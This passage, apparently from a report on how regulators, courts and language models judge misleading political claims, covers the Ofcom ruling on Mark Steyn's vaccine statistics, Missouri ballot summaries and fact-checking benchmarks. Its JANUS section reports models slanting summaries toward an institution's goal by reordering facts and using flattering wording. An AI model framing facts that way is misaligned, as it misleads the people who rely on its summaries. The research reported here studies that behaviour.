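The fourth step decided the case. Sunak's office had an interpretation that made the words defensible, and OSR said that few listeners would have thought of it, not that it was wrong. OSR gave no survey evidence for this, and somebody who follows the public finances might have taken "debt" to mean the ratio and "falling" to mean the latest figures. OSR's reading is more natural for a short political claim, but it is still a judgment about English usage.

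A claim about asylum raises the same problem but has a clearer answer. Sunak said that he had cleared the backlog of asylum decisions by the end of 2023, which most people would take to mean that nobody was still waiting. At that point, 98,345 applications were awaiting an initial decision. The Home Office could point to a "legacy" backlog of older cases, which it had cleared if some sort of initial review counted as clearing a case.

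OSR also gives an example that distinguishes misleading statements from false ones. If interest rates fell from March to April but remained higher than in January, "interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct. "Interest rates are falling" could mislead because it rests on one month's change, and "interest rates are at an all time low" is wrong.

### The average household under OSR's test

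A minister might say of the hypothetical tax bill that "the average household saves $3,450". The bill is a question of significant public interest, and the figure is accurate as a mean. But most voters would take the sentence to mean that an ordinary household will save about that much. That is a descriptive statement, and the wider evidence contradicts it, because 90% of households save $500. The minister also chose the mean when a closely related metric, the median, does not support the claim, and OSR's list includes this kind of selection. OSR would probably call the statement misleading and respond more firmly if the minister kept repeating it.

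OSR would accept the same number in a treasury document about the bill's cost. It could assess much less of the phrase "a tax cut for the rich." It could check any figures the speaker used, and could object if the phrase appeared beside a chart suggesting that nobody else benefits, but it would not decide whether the bill is *for* the rich. OSR says its role is to stop people giving a misleading impression of the statistics, not to judge between political arguments based on them.

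### Vaccine statistics on GB News

Ofcom regulates British broadcasters and can penalise them. Under its Rule 2.2, factual programmes "must not materially mislead the audience". Outside the news, an inaccuracy breaks this rule only if it materially misleads the audience and causes, or could cause, harm or offence.

On 21 April 2022, Mark Steyn, a presenter on the current affairs channel GB News, used UK Health Security Agency figures to compare people who had received a third Covid-19 vaccine dose with everyone else. Ofcom's *Mark Steyn, GB News, 21 April 2022, 20:00* (2023) records the numbers he gave.

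| | Three doses | Two, one or none |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32 million | 31 million |
| Covid cases | Just over 1 million | 475,000 |
| People who spent a night in hospital | 6,750 | 3,576 |
| Deaths within 28 days of a positive test | 1,557 | 577 |

Steyn said there was "only one conclusion" from these numbers, that the third dose had failed and exposed people to a significantly greater risk of infection, hospitalisation and death. He argued that the groups were directly comparable because they were the same size.

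The two groups differed greatly in age. More than 90% of people in every age group over 70 had received three doses, compared with under 0.5% of children under 16. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nine million of ten million old people have had the third dose, and that it halves their risk of death from 300 per million to 150. Then 1,350 old people with the dose will die (9 × 150), and 300 without it (1 × 300). If hardly any younger people die, the vaccinated group will have about four and a half times as many deaths as the other group, even though the vaccine works and the two groups are the same size overall.

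The agency had warned in its reports that the raw data "should not be used to estimate vaccine effectiveness". The programme showed the agency's tables without the footnote that explained why, and Steyn did not mention the warning.

GB News replied that the data did show more people with the third dose dying or needing hospital treatment, which was true. It also said Steyn was giving a personal opinion. A banner read "Mark's take on the vaccine debate", the tables were on screen, and he read out messages from viewers who disagreed. Ofcom answered that Steyn had gone well beyond the raw numbers by saying the vaccine *caused* the difference and presenting this as the only possible conclusion. The viewers' messages did not help GB News much, because Steyn dismissed them. When one viewer raised age, he said "we matched these numbers across all age groups". Ofcom could find no basis for this claim,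 and GB News did not provide one.

Ofcom also found potential harm. Of people aged 12 and over, 86.4% had received a second dose but only 68% had received a third, so many viewers still had to decide whether to get a third dose. Others might have become alarmed about a dose they had already received. In March 2023, Ofcom ruled that the programme had broken Rule 2.2.

Steyn took Ofcom to the High Court. In his written case, SteynOnline's *Statement of Facts and Grounds*, he argued that an inference from facts can be an opinion, and that viewers knew him as a commentator, not a scientist or statistician. He added that calling a conclusion the only correct one shows how strongly someone holds an opinion but does not make that opinion a statement of fact.

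That is a reasonable point about the phrase "only one conclusion". But whether a vaccine raises the risk of death, and whether the figures support that claim, are questions of fact even if the speaker calls the claim an opinion. A commentator who said that the government should not promote boosters to healthy people would have had a much stronger case that this was opinion.

Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed Steyn's case in July 2024. In *Whose line is it anyway?*, Humpherson, the head of OSR, quotes the judge as saying that people may use statistics to provoke, but that Ofcom may insist "that they should not be misused so as to mislead". The judge also noted that the agency's caveats warned against a simple comparison of groups, and that the programme had made one. Humpherson takes the ruling to establish that nobody can dismiss the misleading presentation of statistics as just a matter of opinion.

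According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Former GB News presenter loses High Court battle to quash Ofcom decisions* (2024), the High Court judge found that Ofcom was "entitled to conclude" that there had been a breach, and was far from "obviously wrong" to protect viewers' ability to make informed choices about vaccination. This test gives Ofcom some latitude, because a court may uphold a decision that it would not have made itself.

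Because Rule 2.2 requires harm, it would catch fewer political claims than OSR's test. A talk show host who told the audience that the average household saves $3,450 would mislead them, but Ofcom might struggle to show harm unless viewers were likely to act on the figure.

### Ballot summaries in Missouri

American courts apply a stricter standard when the state itself describes a political proposal. In Missouri, voters see a short official summary of each ballot measure, and state law forbids summaries that are intentionally argumentative or likely to create prejudice for or against the measure. Anyone who thinks a summary is insufficient or unfair can ask a court to change it.

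In 2023, campaigners proposed several versions of an amendment to protect abortion rights. Jay Ashcroft, the Republican secretary of state, wrote summaries asking voters whether they wanted to allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions". A trial judge replaced the wording, and in *Fitz-James v. Ashcroft* a state appeals court largely upheld the replacement, finding that Ashcroft's summaries were "replete with politically partisan language".

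Ashcroft's phrase mixes a factual claim with a loaded one. The proposals would have let the government restrict abortion in some circumstances, so "unrestricted" was inaccurate. "Dangerous" is harder to check because it suggests a comparison without specifying the danger or its size. A campaigner may use the word in an advertisement, where opponents can answer it, but voters expect an official summary to be descriptive, and opponents can't respond to it in the polling booth.

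A September 2025 ruling dealt with an omission. Missouri voters had approved abortion rights in 2024, and Republican legislators then proposed an amendment to repeal them. Their summary listed things the amendment would allow or guarantee, including abortions in medical emergencies, but did not plainly say that it would repeal those rights. A trial judge, Daniel Green, found the summary inadequate for that reason and ordered a new one. Replacing loaded words with neutral ones would not have fixed the original summary, because the missing fact was the amendment's main effect.

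### When an opinion misleads by omission

The US Supreme Court considered sincere opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors argued that the statement was false or misleading.

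The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can contain a factual claim. For example, a company might say it believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a technology no competitor has. That statement is false if competitors have the technology too.

An opinion can also mislead through what it implies about its basis. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. That statement can mislead because a reasonable investor would expect some proper inquiry behind it. It can also mislead if the company knows that the federal government takes the opposite view and does not disclose this. However, a company does not have to disclose every fact against its opinion, because investors know that opinions often involve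 weighing conflicting evidence. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

On this reasoning, "I believe most families will do well out of this bill" could mislead if the minister's own analysts had concluded the opposite. But the law in *Omnicare* covers formal documents for selling securities, and the court stressed that investors expect companies to prepare these with care, while voters expect much less of a leaflet. For political claims, the useful part of the ruling is its distinction between an opinion and the facts a reader will assume lie behind it.

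### "Taxpayer-funded abortion"

In 2010, the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard in Ohio reading "Shame on Steve Driehaus! Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion". Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. He complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against false statements about candidates. A commission panel found probable cause by two votes to one, and the billboard never went up. Driehaus lost his seat and dropped the complaint.

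Both sides could cite the Act in support. It subsidised private insurance, and some subsidised plans could cover abortion, but insurers had to pay for most abortions from separate premiums, not the federal subsidy. Without the phrase "taxpayer-funded", the two sides could probably have agreed on these facts. They would still have disagreed about whether subsidising the rest of a plan amounts to funding the abortions it covers. A voter would have been wrong to think that the Act paid clinics directly, or that no subsidised plan could cover abortion.

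The group challenged the Ohio law as a violation of free speech. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the challenge could go ahead because the group faced a credible threat of further proceedings. The Court did not decide whether the billboard's claim was true. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016. Among other faults, the law covered false statements that were not material, had no way to screen out frivolous complaints, and could leave a speaker under suspicion until after the election.

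Driehaus also sued for defamation, but the claim eventually failed. In 2011, a federal district judge in that case said that the Act plainly did not provide for taxpayer-funded abortion. The judge treated this as a clear question of fact, although it looks at least partly like a dispute about the word "funded".

### What the tests have in common

These bodies work in different areas of law, but all of them need something factual to examine and something to compare it with.

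| | What it examines | Evidence | Whose understanding | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSR | Descriptive statement based on statistics | Wider relevant statistics | A reasonable person | Public interest |
| Ofcom's Rule 2.2 | Portrayal of facts | Source data and its caveats | The audience | Actual or potential harm or offence |
| Missouri courts | Official summary | The proposed measure | Voters | Fairness of the vote |
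| *Omnicare* | Facts that an opinion implies | What the company knew and did | A reasonable investor | Decision to invest |

Regulators and courts usually judge how a reasonable reader would understand a statement rather than measure how actual readers do. A note in the Office for Statistics Regulation's first paper explains that the "average consumer" in European advertising law is not a statistical test, and that regulators may decide how such a person would typically react. Some misinformation researchers want experiments on what readers come to believe, which would be better evidence than most regulators use. But a regulator that had to run an experiment for every complaint would settle very few during an election campaign.

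The tests require a misleading statement to be material, so they don't penalize every imprecise word. Britain's advertising regulator decided that calling part-fibre broadband "fibre" was unlikely to mislead consumers. Its research suggested that people paid little attention to the word and would not change their choice once they knew what it meant. The High Court let the decision stand. By the same standard, a politician who rounds $3,450 up to $3,500 does not need correcting.

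None of these tests settles how to treat value-laden labels. OSR limits itself to descriptive statements, and Ofcom's rule covers only factual matters. The Missouri courts do review loaded language, but only in the state's own summaries. English libel law also separates fact from opinion. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) reports a case about a tweet by Richard Tice, the deputy leader of Reform UK. The trial judge found that the tweet meant the green energy entrepreneur Dale Vince "supports the murderous and antisemitic terrorist organisation Hamas", and held that this was an opinion. The Court of Appeal dismissed Vince's appeal in July 2026. "Supports" might look like a factual claim about what Vince had said or done, so a sentence's form is a poor guide to how a court will classify it.

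### Objections to regulators judging political speech

Steyn's lawyers argued that Ofcom had no power to act against his programme. Parliament had told Ofcom to secure accuracy in the news and to prevent misleading advertisements, but for other programmes it had referred only to "offensive and harmful material". SteynOnline's document says that if Parliament had wanted protection from misleading opinion programmes, it would have said so. It also argues that viewers who refused a third dose could be harmed only if the dose worked, and that Ofcom had made no finding that it did.

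Steyn lost, but the difficulty raised in the second argument is real. A regulator that has to show harm must take a position on what is good for people, and during a pandemic it will usually take the official one. Critics had already argued in *Free Speech Union v OFCOM* (2020) that questioning official advice could not in itself be "harmful" material, but the High Court refused to let that challenge proceed. GB News also objected to Ofcom's May 2020 advice that broadcasters take particular care with statements that "seek to question or undermine the advice of public health bodies". Ofcom replied that it had always allowed such criticism, and that GB News had broadcast a great deal of it before this first investigation of its Covid coverage.

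Ofcom did not need to trust the government to find that Steyn had misled viewers. The comparison could not separate the vaccine's effect from that of age, so it would have been just as bad if the vaccine had been useless. OSR avoids the difficulty over harm by comparing a statement with the evidence and leaving the audience to decide what to do.

Other critics object to Ofcom's reach more generally, including Tettenborn (2025), who regards the regulator as a continuing threat to free speech in *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop*. The article followed a High Court ruling that quashed Ofcom's findings against programmes presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, who had briefly broken off to deal with urgent news. That case concerned impartiality and politicians reading the news, not misleading statistics, so it does not undermine the Steyn ruling, but it does show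 that a regulator can stretch its rules too far. Ofcom accepted the court's guidance and said it would consult on a tighter rule, according to BBC News' *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*.

All these objections are more serious when a regulator or court can punish the speaker. Under the Ohio law, a disputed phrase could lead to criminal prosecution, while a politician who ignores a letter from OSR faces only embarrassment. Britain's advertising regulator avoids almost all such disputes because its code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters.

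Even for people who accept the tests, the time taken to apply them is a problem. Ofcom ruled on Steyn more than ten months after the broadcast, and the court ruled more than a year after that. Rohan reports that philosophers consulted by OSR thought that correcting information after people have absorbed it is ineffective, and that subtly misleading claims easily go unnoticed on social media. Before the 2024 general election, OSR therefore planned to intervene faster and to reconsider which channels it used.

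## How well do models judge half-true and selectively framed claims?

Britain's statistics regulator would judge the claim that the average household saves $3,450 by working out what most people take it to mean, then comparing that with the evidence. Recent language models seem to do the first step very well, but they are much less reliable at the second, at least when they aren't given the evidence.

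Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. The models saw each message, who said it, when and where, and a short note on the context, but not the fact-check or its evidence. One message was a 2023 post by the governor of West Virginia saying that US credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time. The note explained that he was attacking President Biden's economic policies. For each message, the models had to write what readers would probably conclude and choose the main way it misled them, if it did.

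Claude's account of what readers would conclude fully matched the reference answer in 97% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 91%, and the weakest of the five models' did in 84%. The reference answers came from annotators, not from a survey of readers, so these figures measure how often the models matched annotators' guesses about readers. The models did far worse at identifying how a message misled.

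| Main way of misleading | Claude Fable 5 (F1) | GPT-5.6 Sol (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Fabrication | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Real material in the wrong context | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Omission or selective presentation | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Misattribution | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| None (not misleading) | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Macro F1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

An F1 score combines precision and recall. For omission, precision is the share of messages a model labelled "omission" that were real omissions, and recall is the share of real omissions that it found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

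Half-truths usually work by omission, which was harder for both models to judge than exaggeration. That makes sense, because the wording often reveals exaggeration but never a missing fact.

The low scores for harmless messages are harder to interpret, because only 63 of the 2,216 were not misleading. A model that recognised all 63 but also labelled 200 of the roughly 2,050 misleading messages harmless would have an F1 of only 0.39 for this category. Another test suggests that models too often judge accurate claims misleading. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) checks GPT-5.4 against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts, excluding Half True. The model correctly classified 91% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated False or Mostly False, but only 66% of those rated True or Mostly True. However, PolitiFact uses Mostly True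 for accurate statements that need clarification, so a model that rates one of them somewhat misleading may be right.

Yi used GPT-5.6 Sol to draft the reference labels from the full fact-check articles, and human annotators checked and corrected them. This may have inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on some tasks, such as recognising persuasive intent, where it scored 0.97 and Claude scored 0.50. But any such advantage can't explain why Claude did better in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol also often failed to reproduce labels that it had helped write with access to the articles.

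Some of the errors are debatable because the categories overlap. One message uses accurate poverty figures to suggest that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. It could reasonably be labelled either as omitting the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that came with it, or as inviting an unsupported inference about cause. Each message has only one main label, so a model that picks the other reasonable answer gets no credit.

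### Looking up a verdict or reaching one

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether models can reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models could choose any of the six ratings or answer "not enough information". These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but the study is still useful because it compared several ways of helping a model.

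| Model and help | Macro F1 | Same rating as PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.26 | 27% |
| o1, a reasoning model, alone | 0.38 | 42% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 77% |
| GPT-4o with six PolitiFact summaries | 0.90 | 86% |
| GPT-4o with web search and six summaries | 0.92 | 92% |

Macro F1 can be higher than the percentage of matching ratings because a model that declines to answer loses recall but not precision. The two measures can also rank models differently. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would match its ratings 31% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. The program's macro F1 would be 0.08, because it would score zero in the other five categories.

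Standard models used on their own had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Where reasoning helped, it raised scores by about 0.06 on average, and one of Google's Gemini models did slightly worse with it. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The Gemini models did no better with search, and they almost never cited a web page.

GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and may have read it in others. Its ratings matched PolitiFact's 77% of the time, which is suspiciously high. When PolitiFact and the Washington Post checked the same claims in the 2016 presidential race, their ratings matched only 64% of the time. The two figures are based on different claims and rating scales, so the comparison is rough, but a model working independently would be unlikely to agree with PolitiFact more often than another professional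 fact-checker does.

DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise each PolitiFact article, and they added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of every summary. For each claim, software then retrieved the most similar summaries from a database of more than 24,000. When it retrieved six, the right one was among them 98% of the time. The model then only had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy its rating.

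The scores for individual ratings point to copying too. In the best set-up, GPT-4o with search and six summaries, they were as follows.

| PolitiFact rating | F1 |
|---|---|
| True | 0.95 |
| Mostly True | 0.97 |
| Half True | 0.97 |
| Mostly False | 0.96 |
| False | 0.91 |
| Pants on Fire | 0.78 |

The model did best on the middle ratings, which are the hardest for human fact-checkers. This suggests that it wasn't weighing evidence. It did worst on Pants on Fire claims, for which the software found the right summary less often. Without the summary, a model has little basis for choosing between Pants on Fire and False, because PolitiFact separates them by how ridiculous a claim is.

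At the other extreme, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B working alone scored 0.00 for Half True and 0.27 for Mostly False. It found 78% of the Mostly False claims, but only because it gave that rating to about 70% of all claims. High recall for a middle category can mean that a model overuses that rating.

DeVerna and colleagues' experiment shows that models are good at finding and applying an existing fact-check. This is useful because politicians repeat claims, and a user who gets a link to PolitiFact's article can read the reasons for its verdict. It doesn't help with new claims that haven't been fact-checked. DeVerna and colleagues also conclude that models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, rather than by how they reason about it, but the experiment can't show this because that information included the verdict.

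A fairer test would give a model the evidence without the verdict. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a dataset built this way. Annotators deleted the ruling from each PolitiFact article, along with any conclusion that repeated earlier points. Even this gives the model a lot of help, because a journalist has already decided which context matters, and that decision is most of the difficulty in judging a half-truth.

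### Finding what a claim leaves out

Some researchers are trying to automate the decision about whether an omission makes a claim misleading. Their systems look for what the claim omits and then assess whether adding it would change what a reader concludes. The second step is an automated version of Grice's cancellation test. For "The average household saves $3,450", a system would first have to find that nine in ten households save $500, and then infer that a reader who knew this wouldn't expect a typical family to save $3,450. For "Every household gets a cut", it might find that the top tenth gets 87% of the money. That is worth knowing, but the reader would still be right to believe that every household saves something.

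*Beware of deception* (2023) uses an early version of the task, in which a model receives a claim along with evidence from PolitiFact and does not have to search for context. The model labels the claim true, half-true or false. One claim, from a Florida Democratic Party advertisement, is that Governor Rick Scott "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for corporations. PolitiFact rated it Half True, partly because it was unclear whether the tax cuts had caused the education cuts.

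Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) argue in *The Missing Parts* that fact-checking systems usually check whether the evidence supports what a claim states, and so miss half-truths. For 15,000 political claims from PolitiFact, they labelled each claim's inferred intent and how individual sentences of evidence relate to the claim. Intent matters here because an omission is important only in relation to a conclusion.

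Systems that check claims piece by piece can lose this information. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. It adds that splitting a claim into parts may preserve its truth but not what it implies. Formal methods work well on arithmetic. One system accepted none of 600 incorrect financial claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But such a system would also accept the claim about the average household, because the mean is $3,450.

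The most developed attempt to recover missing context from the news is OmiGraph, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the most similar news articles from the few days before the target article appeared.
2. It splits all the articles into sentences.
3. A language model compares sentences from the target with sentences from the other coverage, and describes what the target left out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions".
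4. A neural network combines these descriptions with the text and predicts whether the target is real news or misinformation.

Adding OmiGraph to existing detectors raised their macro F1 on English posts by about 3 to 17 points. The biggest gain, from 0.56 to 0.73, was for a language model that had judged the text alone. These scores measure sorting items into real and fake, so they don't show how often OmiGraph correctly identifies a half-truth.

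Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the omissions in 1,000 articles, half English and half Chinese, into eight types.

| Type | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Background |
| Complexity | The complications of an issue |
| Comparative | Figures to compare with |
| Impact | Possible consequences |
| Accountability | Who is responsible |
| Severity | How serious the risks are |
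| Stakeholder | Other people's viewpoints |
| Political context | Political motives |

Misinformation was more likely to leave out comparisons and other viewpoints, while real news was more likely to simplify. Misinformation was less likely to omit who was responsible or how serious the danger was, presumably because blame and alarm make it spread. A system that flagged every omission would also flag honest reporting, which leaves things out too.

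Wang and colleagues' example shows how hard the second step is. The target said that Chicago officials had adopted "an official policy of protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph found that the target had omitted the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over funding and the mayor's statement that police would not become "political pawns". It inferred that the omission was meant to obscure the city's position, though it had no way to verify the writer's motive. A reader who learned both facts could still believe that Chicago protects criminals, because testing that belief requires knowing what the policy told the police to do. OmiGraph had found a missing viewpoint rather than a missing fact that changes the conclusion.

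In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the real news coverage with omissions invented by a language model. With BERT, a simple text classifier, as the base, macro F1 was 0.71 without OmiGraph, 0.73 with the invented omissions and 0.75 with real coverage. So about half of the improvement did not depend on real coverage. The system may be partly learning what misinformation tends to sound like. That could be enough to sort a news feed, but a user who asks whether a leaflet is honest needs to know what it leaves out.

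A successor, *Latent Causal Void* (2026), partly addresses this by writing out the missing fact as part of its analysis, so a person could check whether it is true and whether it matters. All these methods still depend on somebody having published the fact. If every newspaper repeats the $3,450 figure and none mentions the median, comparing articles will not reveal the omission.

### Models that slant the facts they are given

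A model that has all the facts may still give an unfair account of them. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as which insurance plan to buy, each with three facts in favour and three against. They asked 12 models and model variants for a short summary of each scenario under two conditions. In one, the instructions were neutral. In the other, the model was working for an institution with a goal, such as getting more families to enrol, but was not told to mislead anyone.

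The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal. With a goal, however, they moved favourable facts towards the front in all 12 cases, a shift that was statistically significant in 11, and used more flattering wording in every case. In one example, they described an $8,900 limit on what a family might have to pay in a year as "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net".

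Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored the wording of each sentence against the fact behind it, giving 1 if the wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Having a goal raised the average score by 0.20, equivalent to raising one sentence in five by a full point. More capable models did not consistently distort less, although GPT-5.4 and its smaller version had the lowest overall distortion. Legal scenarios produced almost no distortion, while media, workplace and finance scenarios produced the most.

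Giannouris and colleagues checked 100 of Qwen's framing scores by hand and agreed with 79 of them, for a kappa of 0.685. That kappa is higher than the 0.47 for PolitiFact and the Post, but the task was much easier because Qwen had the original fact next to the sentence it was scoring. The absolute scores also depend on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the measured shift for one model rose from 0.19 to 0.29. The finding that goals produce slant seems solid, but the size of the slant is much less certain.

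Slanted summaries don't always mislead. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which had been written with a goal, and said which, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the evidence justified. They picked the summary written with a goal 56% of the time in the 25 pairs that JANUS scored as most distorted, and 14% of the time in the 25 least distorted. Higher scores therefore went with misleading text, but in nearly half of the judgments on the most distorted pairs, the annotators didn't find the summary written with a goal more misleading.

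For the tax bill, a model working for the finance ministry might write "Every household gets a cut, and even the smallest is a welcome $500". A fact-checking program would find nothing wrong with this, and few readers would form a false belief. If the model opened with the average saving of $3,450 and gave the $500 in the last paragraph, it would still include every fact, but many readers would get the wrong idea. A score for slant alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

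When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, the shift in wording fell by about two-thirds. They tested institutions rather than political parties, so a model writing for a campaign may behave differently.

### Evasive party statements

Political speakers often avoid saying anything definite enough to be a half-truth. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how models interpret this kind of evasion. They had a model rewrite official summaries of party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections so that each party sounded confident but never said whether it was for or against a policy. The rewritten statements used five kinds of evasion, such as demanding an independent review or making support depend on a condition that nobody could measure. They then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6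 Flash to state each party's position.

When a statement was evasive, the correct answer was that it left the position uncertain. In the German test, only 61% of answers made this clear, and 24% added claims that the text did not support. The models mostly read a position into the evasive wording and rarely drew on outside knowledge. When there was no statement at all, their answers acknowledged the missing evidence much more often. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer, and the other two models almost always acknowledged the lack of evidence. But those two often went on to answer from memory, so the average overall score was only 86%, compared with 85% for evasive statements.

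Some of these errors may be reasonable inferences. The German Christian Democrats support arming Ukraine, and the evasive version of their position still called for "decisive action" and spoke of Ukraine's security and the principles of self-defence. Many voters would take that as support. Peters and colleagues used a panel of three other models to judge the answers, and no human readers checked the judgments, so we don't know how many people would have read the statements the same way.

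The result also shows a tension between spotting misleading claims and reporting a party's position. To spot a misleading claim, a model has to infer what readers will conclude from it, but to report a position, it has to include only what the party has committed to. If a party says that it will back the tax bill "only if it places no disproportionate burden on the middle class", a model that reports the likely inference as the party's position turns an evasive statement into a promise. A good answer would say that the statement sounds like concern for the middle class but does not tell voters how the party will vote.

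The models also tended to tone down strong political language, GPT-5.4 most of all. The test's design may explain part of this. A model had standardised the parties' statements for the experiment and more than doubled the frequency of intensifying words, so an answer milder than the rewritten text may have been closer to what the party originally wrote. However, the statements that grew most in the rewriting were no more likely to be softened, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

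### What a score against one fact-checker measures

Most of these tests count a model as wrong when it disagrees with a reference verdict. This method works for a fabricated quotation, but for a half-truth it doesn't distinguish a model that misses what makes the claim misleading from one that finds the same facts and weighs them differently.

If PolitiFact rated the claim about the average household Half True, a model that found the median and chose Mostly False would get no more credit than one that never looked for it and chose True. F1 also ignores the order of the ratings, so an answer one step off counts the same as an answer three steps off.

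High scores can overstate a model's judgment. If two professional fact-checkers give the same rating about two-thirds of the time, a model that matches one of them 92% of the time has learned or looked up that organisation's habits, and it might have scored lower if it had judged the claims independently. The unaided models' scores are therefore easiest to interpret when they are low. GPT-4o's 27% was far below what disagreement between professionals could explain, while a score of 60% or 70% could reflect good independent judgment or bad judgment plus some copying.

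Using several fact-checkers would help a little, because researchers could count a model as wrong only if its verdict fell outside the range of theirs. But very few claims have more than one fact-check, and the range can be too wide to be useful. For example, PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's claim to have won environmental awards Half True and the Post gave it the worst rating on its scale, so a model could have given almost any negative verdict and passed.

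A better method is to have people review the disagreements. When this was done for *NewsBench*, a news test, most of the AI judge's apparent false alarms turned out to be correct or to concern ambiguous claims. Reviewers should probably not know which verdict is the AI's, and it would help to include reviewers from different political sides.

Researchers could also score the steps separately. For the tax claim, they could ask whether the model found the median, whether it identified the belief readers would form, and whether it correctly labeled that belief false. They could check the first and third against the bill's figures, and the second by surveying readers. PolitiFact's rating would then matter only for the final choice between Half True and Mostly False, on which professionals disagree. Yi's dataset comes closest to this approach. It records what a message encourages readers to believe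 separately from what the evidence supports, but it relies on annotators to judge what readers believe.

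## Do a model's political lean and the user's wording change its answer?

A supporter of the hypothetical tax bill might ask a model whether the country needs "tax relief for families", while an opponent might ask whether it needs "a tax cut for the rich". A model with a political lean, a systematic tendency to favour one side, might slant both answers the same way. A model that follows its users might slant each answer towards that user's side. Researchers have found both patterns, but mostly by asking models for opinions about policy. Those results don't by themselves show that a model would misjudge whether a particular claim is misleading.

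### How researchers measure lean

The simplest way to measure a model's political lean is to give it a questionnaire written for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Researchers also compare how a model and how Democrats and Republicans answer opinion surveys, or score the model's answers to open-ended questions. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* combines four methods into one index, including three political orientation tests and a measure of how warmly models write about politicians from each side.

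In most of these measurements, models lean left. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested several companies' models for The Washington Post, using political questions designed by researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that ChatGPT most often argued for the left, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides.

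A developer's politics did not reliably predict its model's political lean. Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an anti-"woke" chatbot, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it gave left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

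A one-sided answer isn't always biased, because the evidence is sometimes one-sided too. Percentages like these therefore depend heavily on which questions the testers choose.

### What users see as slanted

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to judge the partisan slant of the anonymised answers in head-to-head comparisons. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

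Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which did not differ significantly from neutral on average.

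One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba included the claim that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and users saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, a Google model's answer included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Users generally found such answers less biased and of higher quality.

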